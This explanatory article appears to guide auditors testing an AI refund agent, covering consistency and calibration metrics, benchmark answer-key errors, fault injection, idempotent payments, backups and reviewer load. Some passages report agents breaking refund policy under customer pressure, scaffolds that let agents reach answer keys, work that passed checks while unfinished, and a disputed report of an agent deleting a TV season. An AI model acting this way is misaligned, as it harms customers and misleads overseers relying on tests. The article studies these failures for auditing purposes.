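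The ratio can also hide changes in individual outcomes. Suppose the agent gets 285 of 300 requests right in both the original and the reworded form, but 12 requests go from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. The ratio is 1, yet the outcome changes for 24 requests, or 8 percent. Some of those outcomes would have changed without any rewording, so the auditors need to compare this number with the number of changes between two runs of the original text. If 20 requests change between identical runs, the rewording accounts for very little of the change.

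Running each of the 300 original requests five times and each of its five rewordings once takes 3,000 runs, which cost $240 at 8 cents each. The auditors could include translations and messages from people who write English as a second language, since an agent that misreads them would give those customers worse service.

Rabanser and colleagues also changed the format of the data without changing its meaning, for instance by renaming fields and writing dates differently. That test would not have caught the problem with the retailer's price field, which kept its name but began to hold the order total. Auditors need a separate test in which the meaning changes and the right response is to stop.

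### Choosing which refunds a person checks

The reviewers have time to check 20 more refunds a day, and the natural choice is the 20 the agent is least confident about. This works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it had finished a task. They chose this method because most users of commercial models can't see the model's internal probabilities, and using a second model as a judge would add cost and delay. In the refund process, the agent would have to give its rating before the payment. The auditors should test the rating at that point, because an agent may rate a planned refund differently from a completed one.

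There are three ways to score the answers:

- **Calibration** compares confidence with accuracy. If the agent is right on 80 percent of the requests to which it gave a confidence of 80 percent, it is well calibrated. The score is 1 minus the average gap, after grouping requests by confidence.
- **Discrimination** is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guesswork scores 0.5.
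- **The Brier score** is affected by both. It is 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose three agents each handle the same 100 difficult requests and get 90 right. Agent A reports 90 percent confidence every time. Agent B reports 95 percent confidence on 80 requests and gets 76 of them right. On the other 20, it reports 70 percent and gets 14 right. Agent C gets the same requests right as B, but reports 99 percent where B reports 95 percent, and 90 percent where B reports 70 percent.

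| Agent | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Mistakes among the 20 least confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 2 of 10, by chance |
| B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 6 of 10 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 6 of 10 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never varies, so it can't help reviewers choose which refunds to check. Agent C is overconfident, but if reviewers take a fixed number of cases, they would catch as many mistakes with it as with B, because only the ranking matters. Calibration matters if the retailer uses a fixed confidence threshold instead. If reviewers checked every request with confidence below 85 percent, B would send them 20 requests and C would send none. The Brier score would be a poor basis for choosing among these agents because their scores are nearly the same.

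Auditors need a sample of the agent's mistakes to measure discrimination. If the agent errs once in 1,000 requests, 3,000 runs will contain only about three errors, so the auditors have to add difficult requests and cases that the agent got wrong in the past. They should then check how many of the mistakes fall among the least confident 1 percent of answers, the share that reviewers have time to check, because an agent can have a good overall discrimination score and still rank answers poorly in that range.

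### What 15 models scored

Rabanser and colleagues applied all twelve measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA questions, which require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent did every task five times as written. The researchers also tested the agents with five rewordings, changed data formats, and tool calls that each failed with probability 0.2.

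Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The tracker's combined figures for outcome consistency range from 0.55 to 0.87, and nine of the 15 agents score 0.71 or less. An agent that got every task right nine times in ten would average 0.71 over five runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

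Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but rewording still reduced accuracy. On GAIA, scores for rewording ranged from 0.66 (a third of the agent's accuracy lost) to 1.00 (none lost). The best models lost little on τ-bench, where each request allows only a few sensible actions. Refund work is more like τ-bench in this respect, so the retailer has some reason to hope for a good result.

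Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, though it remained weak there, and did not improve on GAIA. Princeton published scores in March 2026 for 13 agents on the 26 airline tasks. Their discrimination ranged from 0.42 to 0.75, and five agents fell below 0.5. If a retailer used those five agents for refunds and sent reviewers the ones with the lowest confidence scores, it would do no better than by choosing at random.

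The newest models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation in the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists cases from earlier τ-bench runs. In one, the agent refunded $200 where the rules allowed $100. In another, it charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. Agents with similar pass^5 scores can also differ in how easily customers persuade them to break policy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined 13 airline tasks in which the customer presses for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had roughly the same pass^5 score.

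The safety score multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, and subtracts the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. In 1,000 refunds, 20 low-severity violations would give the same score, 0.995, as five high-severity ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare disasters, but the safety score can hide them too. The retailer's separate limits for each class of harm avoid this. The violations also need checking, because an AI model identified them.

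By late November 2026, the tracker had no results for any model newer than Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May. In its results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Newer models may be better, but a retailer using one will have to test that itself.

### Mistakes in the answer key

All these scores depend on knowing the right answer, and τ-bench's answer key is often wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. In one, the key required the agent to send a $150 certificate to a customer whose flight was late. The airline's rules allow this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither, so an agent that followed the rules failed. After Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks,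 GPT-5's score rose from 45.3 to 78.9 percent.

Kirgis and colleagues did their own audit before they learned of the earlier one, and found 25 faulty tasks. Excluding them raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones, then checked those tasks by hand. This is an efficient way to find answer keys that mark good work as wrong, but it is much less likely to find keys that accept bad work, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

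Some answer keys pass bad work. ddkang reports in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* that an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of τ-bench tasks. In many tasks the agent should refuse the customer's request, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that crashes also leaves it unchanged, so it can pass too. The problem persists in the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, where *Veritas* (2026) identifies 24 airline tasks that score doing nothing the same as a correct run. τ²-bench also has answer keys that are wrong. In an example from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a customer asks to cancel two bookings and wants to know what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly adds $402 and $306 and answers $708, but the key lists $1,628, which includes the two bookings the customer asked to cancel.

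Correcting the test set changed the measured reliability as well as the accuracy. In the Princeton tables, the best accuracy rises from 58.8 percent on all 50 tasks to 83.1 percent on the 26 sound ones, and the best calibration rises from 0.74 to 0.93. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that predictability and safety improved for almost all agents, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. This is unsurprising for consistency, because an agent that gives the right answer five times against a wrong key fails all five times and so gets a consistency score of 1.

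The retailer's answer key probably contains mistakes too, especially if it consists of past decisions. Any request from the days when the price field was wrong may have the wrong refund recorded as correct. If even 1 percent of the key is wrong, a test of 3,000 requests will show about 30 false failures, while a process at the limit of one failure in 1,000 would produce only three real ones. Two clerks should therefore work out the right refund for each request separately and settle any differences. The auditors can also test two bad agents, one that does nothing and one that refunds every order in full. If either agent passes more than the few requests for which its response is correct, the scoring needs to be fixed.

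### Does an accurate agent still need these tests?

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that better models will make this approach redundant. They accept that an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but argue that agents are still far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Until they reach it, two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways, one on a fixed set of cases that engineers can study and the other on different cases each time. In *New Paper*, their blog post on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that high-stakes autonomous work needs at least 99.9 percent accuracy before reliability stops being a separate problem. They acknowledge that agents would be fully reliable in three years if the trend continued in a straight line, but they don't expect this because they think going from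 90 to 99 percent is about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9.

The objection is partly right for refunds. An agent that meets the retailer's limit of one wrong payment per 1,000 must have an average outcome consistency of at least about 0.996, so measuring consistency adds almost nothing. It is still useful for the kinds of request that the agent handles badly, such as partial returns. Discrimination is useful unless the agent is perfectly accurate, because the retailer also wants to stop the remaining two wrong payments a day.

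Another objection is that varied behaviour can be good. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time is of little use, and an agent that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. The authors reply that users can drop or reweight any measure that doesn't suit their purpose. The retailer might let the wording of its letters vary but require the amount to stay the same.

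The paper acknowledges that its two benchmarks are a narrow sample of the work agents do, and that it used only one scaffold (the program that gives the model its instructions and tools) for each. The tracker shows how much the scaffold can affect results. In earlier runs, the GAIA scaffold lacked a piece of software, so agents failed every task that involved an Excel file. It also left the answers in a folder that agents could open, and let them visit websites with copies of the answer key. A model's results also may not carry over from one kind of work to another. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it a consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. The retailer can use the published results to decide what to measure, but it has to measure its own agent.

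The overall reliability score is also open to dispute, because it gives equal weight to consistency, predictability and robustness. The authors call such choices subjective, though they chose their measures before running the experiments so that the results couldn't influence the choice. They advise users to look at the individual measures that matter most for their work. In the tracker, every agent scores at least 0.84 for robustness, so a third of the overall score barely distinguishes between them. A retailer with time for 20 extra reviews a day would care most about discrimination, which enters the overall score only through the Brier score. Agents A and B differed by 0.01 on the Brier score, although reviewers would catch three times as many mistakes with B.

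## Breaking tools and connections on purpose

Most agents in the Princeton group's tests coped well with failing tools. But an outright failure is fairly easy to handle, because the agent gets an error message and can try again. The order database might instead send half a record, or a payment might go through but its confirmation might get lost. Auditors can cause such faults on purpose, which engineers call fault injection, to see how the refund process responds.

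### An experiment on the order look-up

Engineers at Netflix made fault injection a routine part of running an online service and named the practice chaos engineering. One early tool, Chaos Monkey, shut down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, so every team had to design services that could keep working after losing one. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as an experiment with a control group. One example is the bookmark service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If it breaks, videos should start from the beginning instead of failing to play. To check this, the engineers would make bookmark requests fail for a small group of users, leave a second group alone, and compare how many videos start per second in each.

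An experiment on the refund process's order look-up could go like this:

1. Define normal service in numbers. Suppose the process normally answers 95 percent of requests within an hour and makes one wrong payment a day.
2. Predict what will happen. If the look-up times out, the agent should try three times over ten minutes and then put the request on hold. It should never pay without an order record.
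3. Inject one fault. A small program between the agent and the database withholds the reply. With two faults at once, nobody could tell which one caused a failure.
4. Limit the damage. The fault affects 20 requests, 1 percent of a day's total, and any payment from that group waits an hour before release.
5. Set a stop rule in advance. The experiment ends at the first attempt to pay without an order record, or once five customers have waited more than two hours.
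6. Compare the group with 20 untouched requests, repair whatever went wrong, and run the experiment again.

Netflix judges the result by what users experience. For refunds, that means checking whether the bank has recorded the refund and how long the customer waited. A log of successful tool calls is a poor substitute for these checks. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office e-mail, 99.7 percent of the 1,170 calls made by Anthropic's model Sonnet ran without an observed error. In one inbox-sorting task, the agent's work passed all six automatic checks, but the agent ran out of steps before finishing.

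A stop rule works only if the data arrive in time. Netflix's usual monitoring data were about five minutes old, so the engineers built a separate feed that counted successful and failed video starts every second. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes this and several other precautions. Experiments run only from nine to five on weekdays, when engineers are at work and can respond. All running experiments together may affect at most 5 percent of the traffic in any region, and none may run while Netflix is diverting users away from a region in trouble. A retailer could adopt similar rules, and should probably also ban experiments in the weeks after Christmas.

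### A copy of the process or the live service

The Netflix engineers prefer to experiment on the live service because no copy reproduces it fully and simulated users behave differently from real ones. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short statement of the method last updated in 2019, expresses the same preference. A copy of the refund process would have similar gaps. Its order database might contain only tidy records, and the payment company's test account might never lose a confirmation.

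Experiments can do harm, which is the argument for running them on a copy. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter on limiting the damage, notes that the Chernobyl disaster began with a test of backup power for the coolant pumps. Practitioners seem to be cautious too, since *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on chaos engineering, found surprisingly few sources that covered live experiments, even though these are one of the field's main principles.

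Netflix's bookmark experiment suits a live service because the worst likely result is that some viewers lose their place in a film. A wrong refund costs money, and nobody can recall bank details sent to a stranger. The retailer should therefore use a copy to test any fault that could cause a wrong payment or a leak. It can test a fault on the live service if the worst plausible result is a delay and the process has already passed the same test on the copy.

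A copy also allows a fairer comparison, because the auditors can run the same requests with and without the fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) did this with ten types of fault in 275 runs. A live group of 20 requests is far too small to measure a change in a failure rate near one in 1,000, but it can disprove a firm prediction. If the auditors predicted that all 20 requests would go on hold, a single attempt by the agent to pay one would show that they were wrong.

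### Faults that look like good data

The auditors can inject at least six kinds of fault into the agent's tools:

| Fault | What the agent receives | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Nothing from the order database for 30 seconds | Retry a few times, then hold the request |
| Rate limit | A refusal, because it has made too many calls | Wait before retrying |
| Truncated reply | Two of the three items in the order | Ask for the rest |
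| Changed format | $80 written as "8000", in cents | Hold the request |
| Stale data | An order record from before yesterday's refund | Check for later refunds before paying |
| Plausible but wrong answer | $240 as the price of an $80 item | Compare the price with a second source |

A timeout or a rate limit produces an error, and a truncated or reformatted reply usually looks odd. A plausible wrong answer is harder to detect because it has the right fields, the right format and a believable amount. The agent can catch the mistake only by comparing the answer with other information it has, and nothing in particular prompts it to do so.

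*AgentCheck* (2026) injected twelve kinds of fault into five agents and scored each agent out of ten on each fault. Average scores were between 8.6 and 10 for faults in running a tool, but only between 4.2 and 5.2 for faults in the quality of the data. On the data faults, DeepSeek scored 29 out of 40 and Llama scored 13, so a retailer can't assume that its own agent will be near the average.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine models on 400 tasks with simulated tools. They ran each task without a fault and then with four kinds of fault, which were either open (an error message) or hidden (a well-formed but wrong reply), and either temporary or lasting. They counted a recovery if the agent retried successfully, found another route, or stopped and said so when no route existed. These are the average recovery rates for agents whose instructions warned them that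 tools might fail:

| | Temporary fault | Lasting fault |
|---|---|---|
| Open error | 81% | 38% |
| Hidden error | 28% | 18% |

On average, recovery was 37 percentage points lower when the error was hidden. The refund process may do worse, because the hidden errors in the study contained clues, such as a negative number of items in stock or a reply that contradicted itself. Only someone who knows what mugs cost would notice the error in an order record that lists a mug at $240.

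Across all four kinds of fault, the warning raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 22 to 42 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 26 to 46 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 31 to 44 percent for GPT-5.5. All three still did much worse than on tasks without faults, where they succeeded at least 70 percent of the time. Adding a warning to the refund agent's prompt takes almost no work, but the auditors should also test the new prompt on requests without faults, since an agent that expects bad data may hold valid refunds.

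Larger models alone may not solve the problem. Among the study's six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in ordinary success but only 5 points in recovery. These figures are imprecise because they come from a line fitted to so few models. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) likewise concludes that increasing model size does not provide fault tolerance.

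A check outside the agent is a better defence against a wrong price field than making the agent more suspicious. The payment tool compares the refund with the item's price, but this check fails if the tool reads the price from the same faulty field, because it would compare $240 with $240 and pay. The tool needs a second source for the price, such as the receipt the retailer e-mailed at the time of sale. Auditors can confirm that it has one by injecting the wrong price and watching whether the payment stops.

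### Faults combined with reworded requests

In real use, a tool can fail while an agent is handling an awkwardly worded request, so *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), published in January, tested faults and rewording together. It used 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and two agent designs. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and calling tools, while a Reflexion agent also reviews its own failures before trying again. Gupta paired both designs with two models and ran each task twice at three levels of rewording, with and without faults. This made 960 runs, and another 320 tested particular faults separately, for a total of 1,280.

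Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9 percent) with the original wording. When Gupta changed the wording, for example by adding irrelevant details or mid-request corrections, they succeeded in 141 of 160 (88.1 percent).

The simpler ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9 percent), and the Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67.3 percent). Gupta suggests that Reflexion's self-review may make faults worse, but if the two designs were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in eight. The ranking of faults is similarly uncertain. Agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits, the most damaging fault, and in 79 of 80 with timeouts, the least damaging. Gupta did see agents abandon tasks after a rate limit when they only needed to wait, and auditors can easily check the refund agent's logs for this.

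The benchmark tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Two runs per setting show little about consistency, and the 160 runs at each level of rewording came from the same 20 tasks, so they provide much less evidence than 160 separate requests would. An auditor can reuse the design, but the percentages are weak evidence of how a refund agent running on a current model would perform.

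The simulated timeouts were also unusually harmless. Gupta's program and the one Zhu and colleagues used both returned an error message instead of calling the tool, so the tool had done nothing and the agent could safely try again. In real use, a tool may time out after it has already acted.

### When the confirmation goes missing

Suppose the agent orders an $80 refund and the payment company sends the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent receives only a timeout error. If every request leads to a payment and this happens to 0.5 percent of 2,000 daily payments, an agent that retries without checking whether the first payment went through will make ten duplicate payments a day. The retailer's limit is two wrong payments a day, or 60 a month, so it would use up its monthly error budget in six days.

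Other simple rules fail too. Suppose another ten payments a day time out before the payment company has done anything. The agent can't distinguish these from the first ten. If it assumes that all 20 went through, ten customers never get their money. If it tries to undo all 20 by charging the customers back, it charges ten people for refunds they never received. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) argue in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that no rule on the agent's side can settle such cases safely. The agent could wait, but the request would stay open. It needs help from the tool, such as a way to check what happened or a guarantee that repeating the call is harmless.

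Engineers usually combine three measures:

- **A stable request identity.** The retailer's software gives each refund a number and sends it with every attempt. If the payment company sees the number again, it returns the original result without paying again. Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.
- **An action log.** Before each payment, the software records what it is about to do. After the confirmation arrives, it marks the entry as complete. An entry without that mark is a payment in doubt.
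- **Reconciliation.** For each payment in doubt, the software asks the payment company whether the money went out. It then completes the entry, tries again, or passes the case to a person if the company can't say.

The number has to identify the refund. If the agent generates a new number for each attempt, the payment company will treat a retry as a new refund. If the number comes from the customer's message, a customer who writes about the same mug by e-mail and then by chat may get two refunds. A number built from the order and the returned item avoids both problems. It should not depend on the amount, because a model may set the refund at $80 the first time and $85 the second. Both attempts should carry the same number, and the payment company should reject the second as a conflict.

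The auditors can't assume that the payment tool supports any of this. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface that has four standard labels for a tool's behaviour. One label can indicate that repeating a call is safe, but none can show whether the tool accepts a request number or offers a way to check what happened. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools in the protocol's official registry and found that 26 percent had no labels at all. The share was 47 percent when they left out one publisher that had labelled all of its 44,227 tools. They read the labels without calling the tools, so some tools may be safer than their labels suggest. The auditors should read the payment company's documentation and then send the same refund twice to a test account.

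Even when every call succeeds and nothing gets lost, the result can be wrong. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings go through, the agent cancels the hotel because the total is too high, and the customer is left with a nonrefundable flight. In the refund process, two copies of the agent could each approve a different claim on one order and together return more than the customer paid. The payment tool should therefore also check the total already refunded on the order.

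### Why preventing repeats is not enough

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested these measures in November 2026. Xu built a program that carries out an agent's tool actions and injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes just before and just after an action took effect. The target system kept a separate record of what had actually happened. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, and the counts matched in the main comparisons.

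In 200 trials with crashes and repeated requests, the full version of the program repeated no actions. Each of three simpler versions, which lacked the request identities and action log that prevent repeats, repeated actions in 117 trials. When Xu switched off only reconciliation, the program still repeated nothing, but in all 100 trials where it crashed after the action had taken effect, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. A retailer that installed only request numbers would stop paying customers twice, but every day it would still have refunds it couldn't confirm, and some of those customers might never get their money.

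In another test with lost and delayed replies, the simpler versions repeated actions in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version repeated none. The 34 trials without a repeat all involved changing a case's status, which the target allowed only if the case still had the expected old status. The second attempt failed because the first had already changed the status. The retailer could add the same protection by having the payment tool reject a refund for any item its records already show as refunded.

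All this checking slowed the program to about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version. On the slower machine it managed three actions a second. That could be a serious problem for a busy trading system, but the retailer's 2,000 daily payments would take about 11 minutes. Storage failures matter more for refunds. The full program does not mark an action as complete until it has stored evidence of it, and when Xu made the storage fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. If the retailer's log disk fills up, hundreds of refunds could remain open after customers have received the money. The retailer should decide beforehand whether payments continue in that situation. Stopping them is safer, since late refunds are a minor failure by its own limits.

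Xu's trials reused 24 invented cases. Xu's own target system handled the request identities correctly, which a real payment company might not. The trials also replayed recorded model decisions, so they couldn't include an agent that changes the amount when it retries. The auditors can test for such changes on the copy of the refund process by dropping the confirmations of 200 payments and comparing the payment records with the intended refunds, to the cent.

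### Restoring a backup against the clock

When a fault destroys data, recovery depends on backups. On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, about five weeks before its premiere on the channel TV4. The newspaper's sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server. Örn (2026) reported the same day, in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, that TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

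TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then blamed a "human factor" and a failed backup. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that this did not rule out AI. Five days after the first report, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, wrote that an investigation by TV4 had found human error and no AI involvement. This is the most specific account, though it comes from the broadcaster and contradicts the newspaper's sources. The case is therefore weak evidence about AI agents but better evidence about backups, because TV4 itself says the backup failed. The raw footage survived, but the editors have to re-edit the season, and it will not air until 2027.

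A recovery drill would probably have exposed the bad backup while the original still existed. For the refund process, someone who did not set up the backups should restore the order database to a separate machine, using only the written instructions. Recovery time runs from when that person learns of the loss to when the restored copy produces a correct refund on a test account. If this takes six hours, about 500 requests will be waiting. The auditors should also compare a sample of restored orders with the live ones and note the age of the newest record, since a backup can be months old, as PocketOS's was.

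The drill should include the refunds made since the last backup. Suppose the retailer backs up its database at 2 a.m. and loses it at 5 p.m. At about 83 requests an hour, the restored copy will lack the results of about 1,250 requests, and it will list as unpaid refunds that customers have already received. An agent that processes those requests again could pay all of those refunds twice. Stable request IDs and reconciliation with the payment company prevent this, provided the action log survives, so the retailer has to keep the log on a different system from the database and deny the agent permission to delete it.

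## Loading the process beyond normal demand

When a tool fails, a cautious agent puts the request on hold or passes it to a person. This protects the customer's money but gives reviewers more work. Auditors therefore need to know how much extra work each part of the refund process can handle and which part will fail first. Bridge engineers have a well-developed method for answering the same question.

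### How engineers test a bridge

The simplest measure of spare strength is the factor of safety:

factor of safety = capacity ÷ demand

A bridge that can carry 60 tonnes and has to carry 40 has a safety factor of 1.5. Engineers who assess existing bridges in the United States use a similar ratio, the capacity available for traffic divided by the traffic load. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Primer on Bridge Load Testing* (2019), a bridge with a ratio of 1 or more is strong enough for the vehicles considered. If the ratio is lower, the engineers may recommend a weight limit.

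Engineers define limit states, the points beyond which a structure no longer does what it should. *prEN 1990 Eurocode Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2020), a draft of the European design standard, distinguishes two kinds. Ultimate limit states, such as collapse, concern safety, while serviceability limit states concern normal use, comfort and appearance. A footbridge that sways enough to frighten people has passed a serviceability limit, though it may be nowhere near collapse. The draft also divides serviceability problems into those that remain after the load is removed and those that disappear.

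A bridge passes a proof-load test if it shows no signs of distress under a load heavier than its normal traffic. The American method starts with a load of 1.4 times the weight of a reference vehicle, plus an allowance for the jolting of moving traffic. Engineers raise the factor of 1.4 by 10 percent if the bridge is in poor condition and lower it by 5 percent if it has had an in-depth inspection.

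They add the weight gradually. Lantsoght (2019), in *Methodology for Proof Load Testing*, recommends at least four levels for concrete bridges:

1. 20 to 30 percent of the highest load, to check that the sensors work
2. The load for the serviceability limit
3. A level between the second and the fourth
4. The highest load that the bridge has to prove it can carry

The engineers apply each load level at least three times, hold it for two minutes, and return to a low load in between. They measure how far the deck bends, how much the material stretches, and how wide the cracks open. If the same extra weight bends the deck further than it did before, they stop and look for damage or a broken sensor.

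They also agree on stop rules before the test. Under one of Lantsoght's rules, the test stops when the bridge's stiffness, the weight needed for each extra millimetre of bending, has fallen by 25 percent. The bridge's owner may sometimes allow loading that risks permanent damage, but never loading that risks collapse. A test that ends early still shows that the bridge carried the loads applied up to that point. These precautions follow early load tests in which bridges in Serbia, Switzerland and France collapsed.

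### Two days of a payment fault

The refund reviewers can clear 60 cases a day and receive 40, so their factor of safety is also 1.5. Suppose the payment company starts losing confirmations, and the agent passes every doubtful payment to a reviewer. The reviewers now receive 200 cases a day. Their factor of safety falls to 0.3, and the backlog grows by 140 cases a day.

After two days, the payment company repairs the fault and 280 cases are waiting. Arrivals drop back to 40 a day, so the reviewers can clear 20 old cases a day on top of the new ones:

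days to clear = backlog ÷ (capacity − normal arrivals) = 280 ÷ (60 − 40) = 14

A two-day fault therefore causes two weeks of delays. If the reviewers take cases in order, a customer who joins the queue when it is longest waits almost five days.

The ratio of 1.5 barely shows this, because recovery depends on the difference between capacity and arrivals. The retailer could easily use up that difference without noticing. If it uses the 20 spare reviews a day to check the agent's least confident refunds, as it might well want to, the backlog will not clear until it stops.

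The human fallback fails first, even though customers still send 2,000 requests a day. The retailer can't add reviewers the way it can start more copies of the agent. The reviewers can handle 3 percent of all requests, or 60 a day. The agent normally sends them 2 percent, and the fault raised that to 10 percent. Even a new prompt that makes the agent slightly more cautious could overload them. If the agent refers 4 percent, the backlog will grow by 20 requests a day while that prompt is in use.

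A late refund is only a minor serviceability problem by the retailer's own limits. But suppose someone set the software to approve any case that has waited three days, so that no customer would wait forever. During the second day of the fault, the backlog passes 180 cases, which is three days' work. Cases that join the queue after that will reach the three-day limit before a reviewer gets to them, and the retailer will pay large refunds that nobody has checked. Rules like this one make a gradually worsening process fail suddenly, so an auditor should look for them before running any test.

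### Adding work in steps

The auditors can find the reviewers' limit without waiting for a real fault. They take past cases, remove the decisions, and feed them into the review queue alongside the real ones. The software marks each test case so that approving it can't trigger a payment. The steps might be:

| Cases in the day | Expected backlog that evening | Days at normal load to clear it |
|---|---|---|
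| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 1 |
| 120 | 60 | 3 |

Each step should last at least a full working day. If the process can handle 60 cases a day, a load of 66 adds only six to the queue by evening, and an hour's test would barely show the backlog. People can also work for an hour at a pace they couldn't keep up for a week. After each step, the auditors return to the normal load and check that the queue empties as fast as it should.

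Auditors should record the number of cases waiting, the age of the oldest, and how long reviewers spend on each case. Suppose two reviewers each work eight hours a day. With 60 cases a day, they have 16 minutes for each. At 80 cases the queue stays empty, but the average time falls to 12 minutes, so the reviewers are probably skipping checks. Auditors can check this by planting mistakes in the cases. An auditor who watched only the queue would overestimate the reviewers' capacity by a third.

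The stop rules for this test might end it when a real customer's case has waited more than a day, the time per case has fallen by a quarter, or a test case has triggered a payment. If the auditors stop at 80 cases, they can still report that the reviewers coped with 60.

Auditors have little reason to put real reviewers through the full 200 cases, since simple arithmetic predicts the backlog once it starts to grow. The software is less predictable. For example, the review screen might list only the first 100 cases, or the agent might refer the same case again each time it gets no answer. The auditors can test for both problems by sending 200 cases a day through a copy of the process with nobody reviewing them.

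### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco, including many of its traffic signals. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

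The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's emergency services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
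| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stalled cars |

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. An auditor who had tested one car at one dark signal would probably have passed it, because the trouble began when many cars needed help from the same few people at once.

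Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. The company points out that ordinary traffic caused some of these, and that over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. Someone had to fetch the remaining cars. (Some accounts turned the figure into 1,500 stalled cars, which is far more than were there.)

A second human fallback also failed. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The hotline had already failed under a smaller load on 8 June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

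Suspending the service didn't end the problem at once, because the cars were still on the streets and some were blocking one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for remote workers who deal with each car separately. The backlog itself then makes each case harder to resolve. The same could happen with refunds if customers who have waited three days write again and the agent opens a new case for each message.

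KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. That ratio may be enough when requests are rare and unrelated, but a power cut leaves hundreds of cars needing help for the same reason. A Waymo director told a city hearing in March that the company could increase remote help as demand rose. Waymo representatives declined to say when capacity would grow, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

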